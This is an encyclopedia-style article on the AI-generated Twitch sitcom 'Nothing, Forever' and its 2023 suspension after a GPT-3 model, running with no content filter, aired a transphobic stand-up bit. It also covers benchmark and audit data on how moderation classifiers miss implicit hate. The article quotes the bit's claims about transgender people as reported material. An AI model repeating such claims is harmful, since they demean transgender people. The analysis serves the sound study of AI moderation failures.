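# "Nothing, Forever": the endless AI-generated Seinfeld parody and its 2023 suspension from Twitch

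## The show and how it was made, 2019 to January 2023

"Nothing, Forever" is an animated parody of the American sitcom *Seinfeld* that streams around the clock on the live video site Twitch. A language model, a program that writes text, supplies the dialogue, and other software handles the voices, camera work and characters' movements. The show started in December 2022 and ran for weeks with almost nobody watching. People mostly remember it for early February 2023, when it suddenly drew more than ten thousand viewers at a time and Twitch suspended the channel. The 14-day suspension began on 6 February, after the lead character delivered a transphobic stand-up bit.

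Skyler Hartle, a product manager at Microsoft's cloud-computing business Azure, and Brian Habersberger, a polymer physicist, had the idea for the show in 2019. They had met through the online shooter *Team Fortress 2*. Hartle described the show to Kotaku Australia as a "passion project" that a team of three to seven people had worked on part-time for four years. They worked on it around full-time jobs, according to Gizmodo's *The Real ‘Show About Nothing’ Is a Surreal, AI-Generated Seinfeld Stream*.

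The show began as an art project that would produce "nothing", forever. Its model was David Lynch's *Rabbits* (2002), a series of short web films in which actors in rabbit costumes trade disconnected lines in a living room while a laugh track plays at the wrong moments. Hartle told Kotaku Australia that 1990s sitcoms were "the perfect medium to target" for something endless. Habersberger explained later in 2023, in an interview for 404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’*, that an old sitcom of this kind "doesn't really go anywhere or have any character growth or development". The language models of the time could take in only a few thousand words at once, so they lost track of any long plot, but this was less noticeable in a genre that resets itself every week. The makers borrowed the look from 1990s point-and-click computer games, which also made stiff, blocky figures seem deliberate. They picked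 Twitch for its "community based approach", as Hartle put it in a comment for PC Gamer's *Watch AI generate weird Seinfeld episodes about nothing, forever* (2023).

Hartle and Habersberger released the show under the name Mismatch Media, which they launched at the same time and described as an experimental media lab. By then they wanted more than an art project, and hoped to reuse the software for other shows and eventually offer it to other creators as a platform. Hartle told Vice, in *‘Nothing, Forever’ Is An Endless ‘Seinfeld’ Episode Generated by AI*, published on 31 January 2023, that he was aiming for "Netflix-level quality" in later shows.

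The launch is usually dated to 14 December 2022, when, according to Vice, the non-stop stream began. The channel was live a little earlier. Hartle announced the show on the technology forum Hacker News on 2 December, in a post titled *Show HN* (2022), and Murko's *AI creates endless series that became new Twitch sensation*, written for a streaming-statistics site, dates the first broadcasts to 30 November. The makers probably ran the stream for a couple of weeks before the unbroken run began, though nobody seems to have said so explicitly.

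### Language models, prompts and APIs

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given "Larry walks into the apartment and", the model calculates how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer text until it has written a whole scene. This process doesn't test whether a line is funny, true or fit to broadcast. Any such test has to come from the model's training or a separate check.

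The prompt is the text the model starts from. It can be the opening of a script for the model to continue, or an instruction to write a scene about, say, a new restaurant.

"Nothing, Forever" used GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI first offered to developers in 2020 in several sizes. GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's computers, so the show's software sent prompts over the internet through an API, an interface that lets outside programs use the model, and received scripts in return. OpenAI charged by the length of the text, so the cost kept growing as the show ran. The show could get new dialogue only while OpenAI's service was working.

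It is unclear how much *Seinfeld* material went into the prompts. PC Gamer asked Mismatch Media whether the show drew on the original scripts or episodes, and Hartle answered only that GPT-3 had learned from "the entire corpus of the internet". That is an overstatement, as OpenAI used a filtered sample of web pages, plus books and Wikipedia. But a sample that large very likely included plenty of writing about *Seinfeld*, so the model could have imitated the sitcom even if the makers gave it no scripts. Habersberger told 404 Media in 2023, after the show had returned with a new cast, that the makers defined the characters, their personalities and, to some extent, their relationships, and left the events of their lives to the model.

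### One scene, from script to screen

Here is a scene that Gizmodo Australia's *The Real ‘Show About Nothing’ Is a Surreal, AI-Generated Seinfeld Stream* (2023) transcribed. Yvonne Torres, the show's version of Elaine, announces that she has just had a very strange phone call. The laugh track plays. Larry Feinberg, the Jerry character, asks who it was, and Fred Kastopolous, who stands in for George, bets on the mayor. It was Yvonne's aunt, asking whether she had seen a pig in Central Park that morning. Larry wants to know what Yvonne told her. "I told her I didn't have time to go sightseeing." (The fourth regular, Zoltan Kakler, is the Kramer character and has no lines here.)

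To start the scene, the show's software sent GPT-3 a prompt and got back dialogue for named characters. It then split the text into lines and matched each one to a speaker so that the next stage could use the right voice.

Microsoft's Azure speech service converted the lines to speech, with a separate synthetic voice for each character, according to *Seinfeld's Twitch Moment*. Reviewers called the voices robotic. A flat reading would weaken the sightseeing line, a serviceable joke that needs timing.

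The software then filmed the conversation, using code that Hartle called the "director". In the launch post, *Show HN*, Hartle wrote that this code decided when to cut, which character to show, how long to hold a shot, how long the scene should run and how the characters moved. It could go wrong, and PC Gamer's writer watched the Elaine character try to sit down while her leg swung in a half-circle around her torso.

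Finally, Unity, a program used mostly to build video games, drew the apartment and the characters in 3D as the scene played, and the result was streamed on Twitch. An "episode" lasted about a minute, according to Gizmodo. The stream then showed a still view of New York brownstones, sometimes with an imitation of the *Seinfeld* bass line, before the next scene began.

People made the artwork and the laugh track in advance. HotHardware's *AI Is Streaming An Endlessly Generated Seinfeld TV Show On Twitch* points out that software decided where the laughs went. This explains the laugh after Yvonne's opening line, before anyone had made a joke. Vice found the laughs well spaced but often attached to random or mundane remarks. The makers described everything else, including the music, as "generative", though Hartle added in the launch post that they meant the word "in a non-academic sense". A camera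 cut, for example, can come from a trained model or from a few lines of ordinary code that choose a shot at random, and Hartle's list does not separate the two.

Some press reports attributed more of the show to AI than its makers did. Murko wrote that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, turned the show's text into pictures, and Kotaku Australia listed both DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, another image generator, among the show's tools. The launch post contradicts Murko's account, stating that Unity drew the picture from ready-made artwork and that generating art with Stable Diffusion was still a plan.

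In *Show HN*, the launch post, Hartle wrote that the makers had already connected the show to Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, but that running it full-time cost too much. Cartoon Brew, working from a similar launch post on Reddit, listed Davinci among the planned additions. By 4 February 2023, Gorrell's *The AI-Generated, Never-Ending Seinfeld Twitch Stream, Explained* named Davinci as the model that wrote the script, citing what Hartle had told the news site TechCrunch. Vice's *AI-Generated Seinfeld Show ‘Nothing, Forever’ Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* quotes a staff message confirming that the show was using Davinci on the night of the incident. The switch therefore came within nine weeks of the launch post. Hartle did not say in that post which model was writing the dialogue in the meantime, so the earliest episodes may have come from a weaker model than the one used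 in February.

The makers could have read at most a small fraction of the scripts before they aired. One-minute episodes around the clock come to as many as 1,440 a day, and the staff were a handful of people with other jobs. Their descriptions of the process do not mention anyone approving scripts. Hartle told Vice in January that there was very little human moderation of the stream beyond the filters built into GPT-3. The makers later said that they had "mistakenly" believed OpenAI's moderation was on, Gizmodo reported. When 404 Media asked how they kept up with their own show, Hartle said that the only way was to watch it when you could.

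### The stand-up and the programme guide

*Seinfeld* episodes traditionally opened and closed with Jerry Seinfeld doing stand-up in a club. The parody imitated this by showing Larry alone at a microphone between apartment scenes, telling jokes to an unseen audience. In one joke that Gizmodo recorded, he asked, "What did the fish say when it hit the wall?" and, after a very long pause, answered, "dam". Kotaku Australia reported another, in which Larry asked why animals might eat clowns and answered, "Because they taste funny." The laugh track started only after a long silence, and the transition music cut it short.

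Other attempts had no recognisable joke. In a routine transcribed by Gizmodo Australia, Larry sees a woman with big hair and decides she must be from Texas, then sees one with small hair and decides she must be from New York. He proposes abolishing borders so that everyone's hair will be the same size. The model reproduced the structure of an observational routine (I saw this, then I saw that, so why don't we) but filled it with arbitrary material. Cartoon Brew complained within days that the jokes were repeating, although Kotaku Australia had expected that none ever would.

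Larry performed his stand-up bits alone, which mattered later. In the apartment scenes, another character could answer an odd remark or change the subject, but at the microphone he kept talking.

Every few scenes, the sitcom gave way to a mock programme guide, modelled on the 1990s cable channel that scrolled through the day's listings. Some of the titles were real, such as *Sesame Street* and *All My Children*, and others were generic, such as "News" and "Doctor". Digital Trends guessed that these breaks gave the software time to produce new material while the channel stayed on air. This is plausible because a script had to come back from OpenAI and go through the speech service before anything could happen on screen. The guide did not cover every gap, however. PC Gamer described characters stopping mid-conversation and leaving the scene silent.

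### From sixteen viewers to fifteen thousand

When Vice published its report on Tuesday 31 January, the channel had about a hundred followers and sixteen viewers. Kotaku Australia reported about 3,000 viewers as the audience grew. By Thursday morning, according to Vice, the channel had 47,000 followers and a steady 11,000 or so viewers. Gorrell credits Reddit for the rise and Murko credits the press. The timing supports Murko, although a story like this spreads through both at once.

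The published audience figures look inconsistent because some count concurrent viewers and others count followers. Concurrent viewers are the people who have the stream open at the same moment. Murko gives a peak of 14,300, Hypebeast's *AI-Generated Sitcom Livestream Based on 'Seinfeld' Is a Fever Dream* reports more than 15,000, and 404 Media, looking back months later, gave "something like 10,000". Followers are accounts that have signed up for notices from the channel, whether or not they are watching. Cartoon Brew reported 97,900 followers, and Dot Esports' *What is Nothing, Forever on Twitch?* reported close to 200,000.

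Gorrell's "tens of thousands" of people watching is plausible as the total number of viewers over the week. But *Seinfeld's Twitch Moment* uses the phrase to mean concurrent viewers, and no measured figure for those is that high.

Much of the entertainment was in the Twitch chat beside the stream, where viewers cheered good lines and warmly greeted the microwave when it beeped. Fans started a wiki to record the facts of Larry's world. Gorrell found that the law there required clown noses during rush hour and that Yvonne suspected aliens of running the fish market. Dot Esports reported that chat also influenced the show's content, and Hartle had said something similar to Vice. But he told Gizmodo that letting viewers steer the story was something the makers wanted to add in future, which is probably closer to the truth.

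Habersberger told 404 Media that they had expected slow growth, and attributed the surge largely to luck. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had come out two weeks before the show's official start, and people were suddenly curious about what AI could write.

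## The stand-up bit, the suspension and the makers' two explanations, February 2023

On the evening of Sunday 5 February 2023, the show lost its connection to Davinci, the GPT-3 model that was writing its scripts. Viewers saw one empty room after another, presumably because the animation software was still drawing the sets while no dialogue arrived. Game Rant places the glitches in the hour before the stand-up set, but it also gets the date wrong and mistakes the two language models for content filters, so this timing is approximate.

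Vice's *AI-Generated ‘Seinfeld’ Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* printed the full message that staff posted on Discord, the show's fan chat server. Staff called the problem an outage and wrote that they had since found "the root cause of our issue" with Davinci, so part of the fault may have been in their own software.

To keep the show on air, the makers switched to Curie, a smaller, faster and cheaper GPT-3 model. A viewer who watched that night commented under The A.V. Club's *That AI Seinfeld show has been given a Twitch suspension* that the screen showed something like "Making sense mode: off" and that much of the dialogue was gibberish. Game Rant also mentions a "nonsense mode". The label may have marked the switch to Curie, as the commenter guessed, but the makers don't mention the label in their published statements.

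Vice dates Larry's stand-up set to late Sunday night, while The Washington Post's *AI generated an endless ‘Seinfeld’ parody* (2023) dates it to early Monday morning. Both could be right, since the United States spans several time zones.

### What Larry said

Larry complained that there were about fifty people in the club and nobody was laughing, and he asked for suggestions. He said he was "thinking about doing a bit" claiming that being transgender is a mental illness, that liberals are all secretly gay and want to force their views on everybody else, or that transgender people are ruining society. He then said he would stop because nobody was laughing, thanked the crowd for coming and asked where everybody had gone.

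The real audience was probably far larger than fifty. In the week before the suspension, the stream usually had more than 8,000 concurrent viewers, according to The Atlantic's *More Seinfeld Than Seinfeld Itself* (2023).

Larry listed claims that he might build a routine on, but none of them had a punchline. Urquhart, in *Transphobic AI Seinfeld!*, criticized the show for this, along with human comedians who do the same. The A.V. Club said a charitable viewer could take the set as a comment on lazy stand-up, but thought it pointless to ask what a robot intended. One of its readers argued that the opening changes the meaning, because Larry has already lost his audience and so reaches for something more outrageous.

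The ending, which struck some people as eerie, probably didn't show an awareness that the material was offensive, although Engadget's *AI Seinfeld was surreal fun until it called being trans an illness* described it as almost like that. Larry remarks on the silence before the offensive lines as well as after them, and comics complaining about a silent audience are common in writing about stand-up, which GPT-3 would have learned from in training. The model also had no way to detect the audience's reactions. Peters, in *The AI-powered Seinfeld spoof is set to return to Twitch*, reported that Mismatch Media had built a system for viewers to interact with the show but had decided not to launch it.

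### The suspension and Twitch's rule

Soon afterwards, Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days. Visitors to the page saw a notice that it was "temporarily unavailable" because of a violation of Twitch's guidelines or terms of service. Xander, one of the show's creators, announced on Discord that the suspension was "due to what Larry Feinberg said tonight" and that the team had appealed. Staff made most of the Discord server read-only. Fans posted AI-generated pictures of Jerry Seinfeld holding a transgender pride flag in a thread that stayed open.

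Xander sounded certain about the reason for the suspension, but the makers seem to have inferred it. Silberling (2023), in *Twitch suspends AI-generated Seinfeld parody over transphobic jokes*, reported that Hartle had not communicated directly with Twitch and that the makers were relying on the timing. Leeman, in *AI-Generated Seinfeld Banned From Twitch After Character Gets Transphobic*, noted that the suspension came shortly after the clip began to go viral.

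Twitch declined to discuss the case with The Washington Post, citing privacy, but sent the newspaper an extract from its guidelines that prohibits discrimination based on gender and gender identity. Twitch came no closer than this to publicly confirming the reason for the suspension.

The policy behind that extract had been in force since January 2021. In *Introducing Our New Hateful Conduct & Harassment Policy* (2020), Twitch listed gender identity among the characteristics it protects and explained that its staff would look at the content of a statement "rather than relying solely on perceived intent". This rules out the obvious defence that nobody at Mismatch Media had written the lines or wanted them on air. A later version of Twitch's *Community Guidelines* is more explicit. It applies to all content on the service, including video, and introduces its examples of hateful conduct with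 the words "regardless of your intent". One example is a statement that a protected group is mentally deficient, which is close to Larry's first premise.

The 2020 policy made one allowance for material that a streamer had not created. Twitch would not punish a streamer for hateful symbols that a game's developers had put into the game, provided the streamer didn't exploit them. That could hardly have helped Mismatch Media, which had made the show itself and was responsible for what its channel broadcast, whether a person or a program wrote it.

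Temporary suspensions under the policy lasted from 24 hours to 30 days, depending on how severe the violation was, whether it was a repeat and the user's record. The show's 14-day suspension was around the middle of that range. One A.V. Club reader thought it was too long for a first offence that was obviously a mistake. Twitch doesn't publish its reasoning in individual cases, so its reasons for choosing 14 days are unknown. The appeal does not seem to have shortened the suspension, since Peters wrote on 18 February that it would lift the following Monday, exactly two weeks after it began.

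Silberling credited Twitch's moderation systems with catching Larry's set quickly, but complained that the platform had been less consistent in dealing with people who deliberately harass transgender users. Software may not have caught the set, however. Twitch's guidelines describe a safety team that reviews users' reports around the clock, and any of the thousands of people watching could easily have reported it.

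### The first explanation and the correction

A staff member with the username tinylobsta posted the first explanation on Discord that same night, blaming the offensive text on the switch to Curie. (Gizmodo's *Twitch Kicks AI-Generated Seinfeld Show Off Air After Not-Jerry Makes Transphobic Remark* attributes the post to Hartle.) The staff member wrote that OpenAI's moderation tools had "worked thus far for the Davinci model, but were not successful with Curie", and that the team would not use Curie as a fallback model again. On this account, the show had had a working filter for weeks, and the filter failed when the model changed.

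Later on Monday morning, according to Gizmodo, the developers posted a correction. They had "mistakenly believed" they were using OpenAI's moderation system, when they had never put it in place. They said they would add OpenAI's moderation endpoint before going live again. The endpoint is a free classifier that scores text for hate and other categories, but only when a developer requests it. They were also looking into a second system as a backup.

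Hartle gave the clearest explanation in an email to The Washington Post. The team had assumed that moderation was "baked into the Davinci and Curie models", he wrote, "but we were unfortunately mistaken". Since he named both models, Davinci's scripts must also have been going out unchecked before the night of the switch.

The mistake was easy to make. The Washington Post found that OpenAI's usage policy recommended the free moderation tool to developers but did not make clear whether GPT-3 moderated its own output.

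Hartle's other emails were harder to follow. Kotaku's *Twitch's Popular AI-Powered Seinfeld Show Gets Banned For Transphobia* (2023) quotes him admitting that the team had wrongly believed it was "correctly leveraging" OpenAI's tools. A paragraph later, it quotes him repeating the original Discord post, including the claim that those tools had worked with Davinci. Kotaku does not note the contradiction. In The Guardian's *AI-generated Seinfeld parody banned on Twitch over transphobic standup bit* (2023), the admission becomes a statement about Davinci "not correctly leveraging" the moderation systems, which implies that the model was responsible for using them. The word "correctly" is also ambiguous, since it could describe a filter that was connected but badly set up.

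The evidence favours the correction. The makers wrote it after looking into the problem, and it makes them look worse, because it means the show had no OpenAI filter at any point in its run. It also fits Hartle's statement to Vice in January, before anything had gone wrong, that the show relied on filters built into GPT-3. The moderation endpoint scores whatever text a developer sends it, so switching models should not have stopped it working. When staff wrote that the tools had "worked thus far", they probably meant only that they hadn't noticed anything this bad.

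All of this relies on the makers' statements, as no outsider seems to have inspected the software. In their correction, the makers did not withdraw their earlier claim that Curie wrote the lines.

### How the first explanation survived

Many readers never saw the corrected explanation. Vice's early report included only the first post, and other outlets relied on it. On the Monday, The A.V. Club reported that Curie lacked "the same level of content moderation".

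The correction was easy to misread. The passage that most outlets quoted mentions neither Davinci nor Curie, so readers who had seen the first post could take it to be about Curie alone. Engadget quoted both posts in order but still described a model change that "inadvertently left the stream without moderation tools", as though the switch had turned them off. Silberling similarly wrote that the show had used Davinci with OpenAI's filter, and that the team failed to set the filter up properly after moving to Curie.

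Others described a technical incompatibility. Later that week, The Atlantic reported the creators' explanation that Curie "could not accommodate" OpenAI's moderation tools. The Decoder's *24/7 AI Seinfeld show is back on Twitch* (2023) reported that Davinci's moderation did not seem compatible with Curie, and left that statement in place below a March update. Several months later, 404 Media blamed a "fallback system" without content moderation. Curie did lack moderation, but this description suggests that the usual system had it.

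Some outlets got it right. Gizmodo reported on the day that the moderation had never been in place, and a later article in Gizmodo Australia gave the first post and then the correction, as did Peters in The Verge. But the mistaken version makes a neater story, in which Mismatch Media made one bad decision under pressure and replaced a safe model with an unsafe one. Engadget drew a moral from it, advising developers to keep their filters in place even if that means downtime. Mismatch Media never faced that choice, because the show would have been just as unfiltered if it had stayed with Davinci.

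### How the press read it

Most reports treated Larry's set as a case of bias learned from training data. A language model trained on internet text also learns from the hateful parts and can reproduce them. Engadget called this "hate in, hate out", and The Decoder described the incident as "the worst kind of AI bias". Vice and Gizmodo both explained that developers have to add moderation to hold back such output, and mentioned the low-paid workers abroad whom AI companies hire to help with it.

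This reasonably explains where the phrases came from, since Larry's premises are familiar slogans that nobody at Mismatch Media had to supply. It doesn't fully explain what happened that night, because Davinci had also learned from internet text and had written weeks of scripts that The Washington Post called "harmless, if awkward".

Engadget also compared the show with Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, Tay, which lasted about 16 hours in 2016 before Microsoft took it down. The comparison is loose, because users had taught Tay to repeat racist and misogynistic remarks, whereas nobody in the Twitch audience is known to have fed Larry anything.

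A few writers focused more on the comedy business. Silberling found it darkly ironic that Twitch had suspended what was "basically a robot" just as Dave Chappelle won a Grammy for *The Closer*, which critics had called transphobic. The A.V. Club joked that the software had wanted to speed through the usual career of an admired comedian who alienates the audience.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also records the event as *Incident 462*, dated 6 February 2023. The entry lists Mismatch Media as the deployer, OpenAI and Stability AI as the alleged developers, and Twitch users and transgender and LGBTQ communities as those harmed. Stability AI's inclusion is odd, since its image generator, Stable Diffusion, was only a planned addition at launch and had nothing to do with Larry's words.

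An automatic classifier labelled the incident as unintentional exposure to toxic content, with "AI" as the main cause. The "AI" label fits the first explanation better than the correction, in which people forgot to connect a filter. The entry's summary mentions neither the models nor the filter, so readers have to look for the explanations in the five attached press reports. Vice and The Atlantic give the first explanation, Kotaku gives both, and The Guardian's version is muddled. Only The Washington Post states plainly that the team had not been using OpenAI's moderation tools.

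## What the model switch and the missing filter each explain

The makers' correction addressed the missing filter but did not retract their claim about Curie. The model switch and the missing filter could both have contributed to the incident. The model affects how often hateful scripts are written, and a filter affects how many of them reach the audience.

### Curie and Davinci

In the statement that Kotaku printed, staff called Curie "the predecessor to Davinci". Gizmodo repeated the word "predecessor", as did Engadget's *The AI Seinfeld show 'Nothing, Forever' is back on Twitch* a month later. This is mostly wrong, because Curie and Davinci were two sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold side by side.

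OpenAI did not say how big Curie or Davinci was. The research group EleutherAI estimated their sizes by running both models on standard tests and comparing their scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-3 models of known size. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, Curie scored 68.5%, close to the 67.4% published for a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Davinci scored 78.1%, close to the 78.9% published for a model with 175 billion. If the estimates are right, Davinci was about 26 times as large as Curie.

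Curie was also much cheaper than Davinci. On 31 January 2023, six days before the suspension, a user asked on a Microsoft support forum which GPT-3 model was best (Chris, 2023, *GPT-3 models*). A Microsoft moderator replied with OpenAI's description, which said Curie could do many of the same tasks as Davinci, faster and for a tenth of the cost. By that description, Curie was a reasonable fallback.

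Calling Curie a "predecessor" is defensible in one sense, because text-curie-001 belonged to an older generation than the newest Davinci, text-davinci-003. By 2023 OpenAI offered several versions of each model size. The originals simply continued whatever text they received, while newer versions, such as text-curie-001, had extra training in following instructions. Text-davinci-003 came out on 28 November 2022, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*. Gizmodo reported that Curie's training data ended in 2019 and Davinci's in 2021. The 2021 date must refer to a later Davinci, since the original went on sale in 2020.

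These newer versions also differed in how OpenAI had trained them. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank several outputs for the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is adjusted to produce text that the second model scores highly. OpenAI trained text-curie-001 with supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method in which the model learns to imitate good examples. People wrote some of the examples, and the others were model outputs that people had given top marks.

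If the show went from text-davinci-003 to text-curie-001, it switched to a smaller model that was also trained differently. But the makers seem to have published only the names "Davinci" and "Curie", not the full version names. Gizmodo may have taken its dates from OpenAI's documentation rather than from the makers.

### Was Curie more toxic?

OpenAI's researchers had already tested whether instruction training made GPT-3 less offensive, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank outputs, and used that work to train GPT-3 models of three sizes. The researchers then gave the models sentence beginnings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection taken from the web, and checked how the models continued them.

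When prompted to use respectful language, the retrained models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than ordinary GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When prompted for maximally biased text, the retrained models were more toxic than ordinary GPT-3 models of the same size. Instruction training had mainly made the models better at following prompts. That training would have given "Nothing, Forever" little protection unless the show's makers prompted the model for inoffensive jokes, and they haven't said whether they did.

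HELM, a benchmark that Percy Liang and colleagues introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), tested Curie, Davinci and many other models under the same conditions. Each model wrote five continuations for each of 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Google's Perspective API classifier scored every continuation, and any score above 0.5 counted as toxic.

Google keeps retraining Perspective, often without announcing it, so old and new scores are not comparable. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, therefore rescored all the HELM texts in April 2023. With the new scores, text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd of 37 models, where first is least toxic, although its texts were exactly the same. These are the rescored results for the models the show could have used:

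| Model | Toxic continuations after non-toxic openings | Toxic continuations after toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| text-curie-001 | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 2.5% | 10.1% |
| Curie (original) | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Davinci (original) | 2.7% | 10.0% |

Of the Davinci models, only text-davinci-003 did better than Curie on this test. If the show had been running on an older Davinci, the switch to Curie would have slightly reduced the toxicity that the test measures. A request for a sitcom scene is probably closer to a non-toxic opening, after which text-curie-001 was 1.7 times as likely as text-davinci-003 to write something toxic.

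The test is an imperfect guide to Larry's set. Perspective defines toxicity as rudeness that might make people leave a discussion, so it can penalise swearing while missing a politely worded slur on a whole group. HELM also counted identical toxic continuations only once, which favours a model that repeats itself.

### How long an unfiltered show can last

A show with no filter might seem safe for weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stand-up set in 10,000 is hateful and the show airs 200 sets a day. The first hateful set would air after 50 days on average. "Nothing, Forever" had been running for about 54 days when Twitch suspended it, and the chance of at least one hateful set in that time would be about 66%.

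If a filter catches 90% of hateful sets, only one set in 100,000 is both hateful and broadcast. The average wait for an incident then rises to 500 days, and the chance of one within 54 days falls to about 10%.

Nobody has published the show's real rate. The closest thing to a reference point comes from OpenAI's production traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper on OpenAI's moderation classifier, reports that 0.17% of a random sample of text from that traffic was hateful, or 17 texts in 10,000. People presumably wrote some of that text, and some of them may have been trying to get hateful output, so a sitcom's rate should be lower. Still, one in 10,000 is not an especially pessimistic guess.

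On these numbers, the missing filter is enough to explain why an incident happened at some point in the first two months, but not why it happened on the one night when the show was using a different model.

### Was the timing a coincidence?

The makers didn't say how long Curie was running. If it ran for three of the show's roughly 1,300 hours on air, and the two models were equally risky, the chance that the first offensive set would fall within those three hours is about 0.2%.

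That figure exaggerates the coincidence, because hardly anyone was watching before 31 January. Larry could have said something just as bad in early January without anyone reporting it. Over just the six days (144 hours) when the show had a large audience, the chance is about 2%. This assumes Curie ran for three hours. If it had run for twelve, the chance would be about 8%.

So the switch probably mattered. But the difference in toxicity that HELM measured between Curie and Davinci is too small to explain the timing. If Curie was 1.7 times as risky as Davinci, the chance that the first offence would come from Curie rises only from 2% to about 3.5%. For that chance to reach 50%, Curie would have to be about 47 times as risky.

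The switch to a smaller model may have mattered for this particular show. The makers had presumably adjusted their prompts until Davinci gave good results, and a much smaller model might have followed the same prompts poorly and produced material that Davinci didn't. One viewer remembered gibberish, which fits this explanation. But other things may have changed that night too. The fault that cut off Davinci could have damaged the prompts, or the fallback could have used different settings, such as one that makes the model choose less likely words. A single incident isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. That would take thousands of runs of the show's own prompts through both models, and Mismatch Media doesn't seem to have published any such test.

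### How the moderation endpoint worked

OpenAI's earlier content filter for GPT-3 classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) describes it as constantly screening the model's output, so Mismatch Media was not alone in thinking that moderation came with the model. The filter was also prone to false alarms, and once rated a positive statement containing the word "lesbian" as unsafe.

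OpenAI released its moderation endpoint in August 2022. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented it in *New and improved content moderation tooling* as a faster and more accurate tool that developers could use with a single API call. It was free for text generated through OpenAI's API, which included all of the show's GPT-3 output.

After GPT-3 returned the script for one of Larry's sets, the show's software would have sent it to the moderation endpoint in a separate request. There, a classifier built from a small GPT model gives the text a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as hate or violence. The reply contains these scores, a yes-or-no flag for each category, and an overall flag that is on if any category is flagged.

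The endpoint doesn't block anything, so the show's software has to act on the reply. It could discard the script and request another from GPT-3, or fill the gap with the programme guide. If it ignores the flag, Larry performs the set. "Nothing, Forever" had a convenient place for this check, because the script came back before the speech service and the animation software started work on it.

### Would it have caught Larry's set?

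OpenAI's labelling rules leave some room for argument. Markov and colleagues write in the technical paper that the rules counted derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements as undesired content, but excluded hate speech in context, such as when a writer quotes someone else's statement to comment on it.

A person applying the rules would probably have labelled the set hateful, even though Larry only says that he is thinking about doing a bit and then drops it. A generous reader could say that he mentions the claims without endorsing them, but he doesn't attribute them to anyone or criticise them, and he gives up only because nobody is laughing. His phrase "how being transgender is actually a mental illness" also takes the first claim for granted.

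The classifier, however, learned from labelled examples rather than reasoning through the rules, and two of its weaknesses would have made a flag more likely. It made little allowance for fiction, and Markov and colleagues acknowledge that it would count a line such as "I will kill you" as violent even where a story made it acceptable. It could also give higher hate scores to text containing the word "gay", which Larry used in the same set. The researchers had reduced this bias but not eliminated it. The bias might have helped to stop Larry, but it could also have stopped a harmless joke about a gay character.

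On OpenAI's public test data, the classifier scored 0.80 for hateful content and Perspective scored 0.69, where 1 would mean ranking every hateful text above every harmless one. Judging by the rules and the general results, the endpoint would probably have flagged Larry's set, but nobody seems to have published a score for the set itself.

### What later audits found

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's endpoint and four competing services in 2024, using more than five million queries. The texts came from four collections, each half hateful and half harmless. The endpoint missed about 9% of the hateful texts in a collection of short, explicit posts, 26% in one of longer explicit comments, and 53% in one of stereotypes and implied insults.

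Larry's set falls between these. It names its target and states its claims openly, but contains no slurs or threats. In the invented example above, the three miss rates would give an average wait of about 560, 195 and 94 days for a hateful broadcast. The example's 90% filter is therefore close to the best of these results, and a real filter could do much worse.

The endpoint missed few short posts, but it wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless posts in the same collection. Across the five services, Hartmann and colleagues found that classifiers often relied on group names to predict hate. The classifiers missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate or used reclaimed slurs. This kind of filter could block a sympathetic scene about a transgender character and still let through a subtler version of Larry's routine.

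Television scripts are harder to moderate because they are full of material that moderation rules prohibit. In *Auditing GPT’s Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) collected synopses of 1,392 episodes from 100 popular American shows and had two later OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write scripts from them. The moderation endpoint flagged about 18% of the generated scripts. It also flagged 69% of 81 real scripts from the same shows, but these were around twenty times as long, so they had more chances to include a violent line.

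Violence was the most common reason. Comedy and romance had the lowest scores among the generated scripts, so a sitcom about nothing would probably lose fewer scenes than these averages suggest. Scores for hate were very low throughout, which Mahomed and colleagues note could mean either that television contains little hate or that the endpoint is bad at finding it. The endpoint's scores for the same script varied slightly between runs, so they ran each generated script through it 20 times. A script near the threshold might pass on one run and fail on another.

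Stricter filtering also restricts comedy. Comedians who tried writing with language models for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) complained that built-in safety measures kept them away from sexual material, dark humour and offensive jokes. One was disappointed that a scene "wasn't a little bit offensive". Some would have preferred to set the limits themselves. A separate classifier allows more of that control than a model's built-in refusals, because the developer can choose which scores matter and set the thresholds. But a comedian reads the output before performing it, and nobody at Mismatch Media was checking Larry's lines before they aired.

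Another approach is to give a general language model a written policy and ask whether a text breaks it. Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Guardians*, tried this with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers. It detected hate speech better than OpenAI's moderation endpoint did. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the endpoint, which used OpenAI's own definitions, while GPT-4o was given the definition used to label the comments. For a Twitch show, though, being able to supply a definition is an advantage, because the developer could use Twitch's rules, which explicitly mention gender identity. OpenAI's current description of its hate category lists gender and sexual orientation, but not gender identity.

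### The endpoint in 2026

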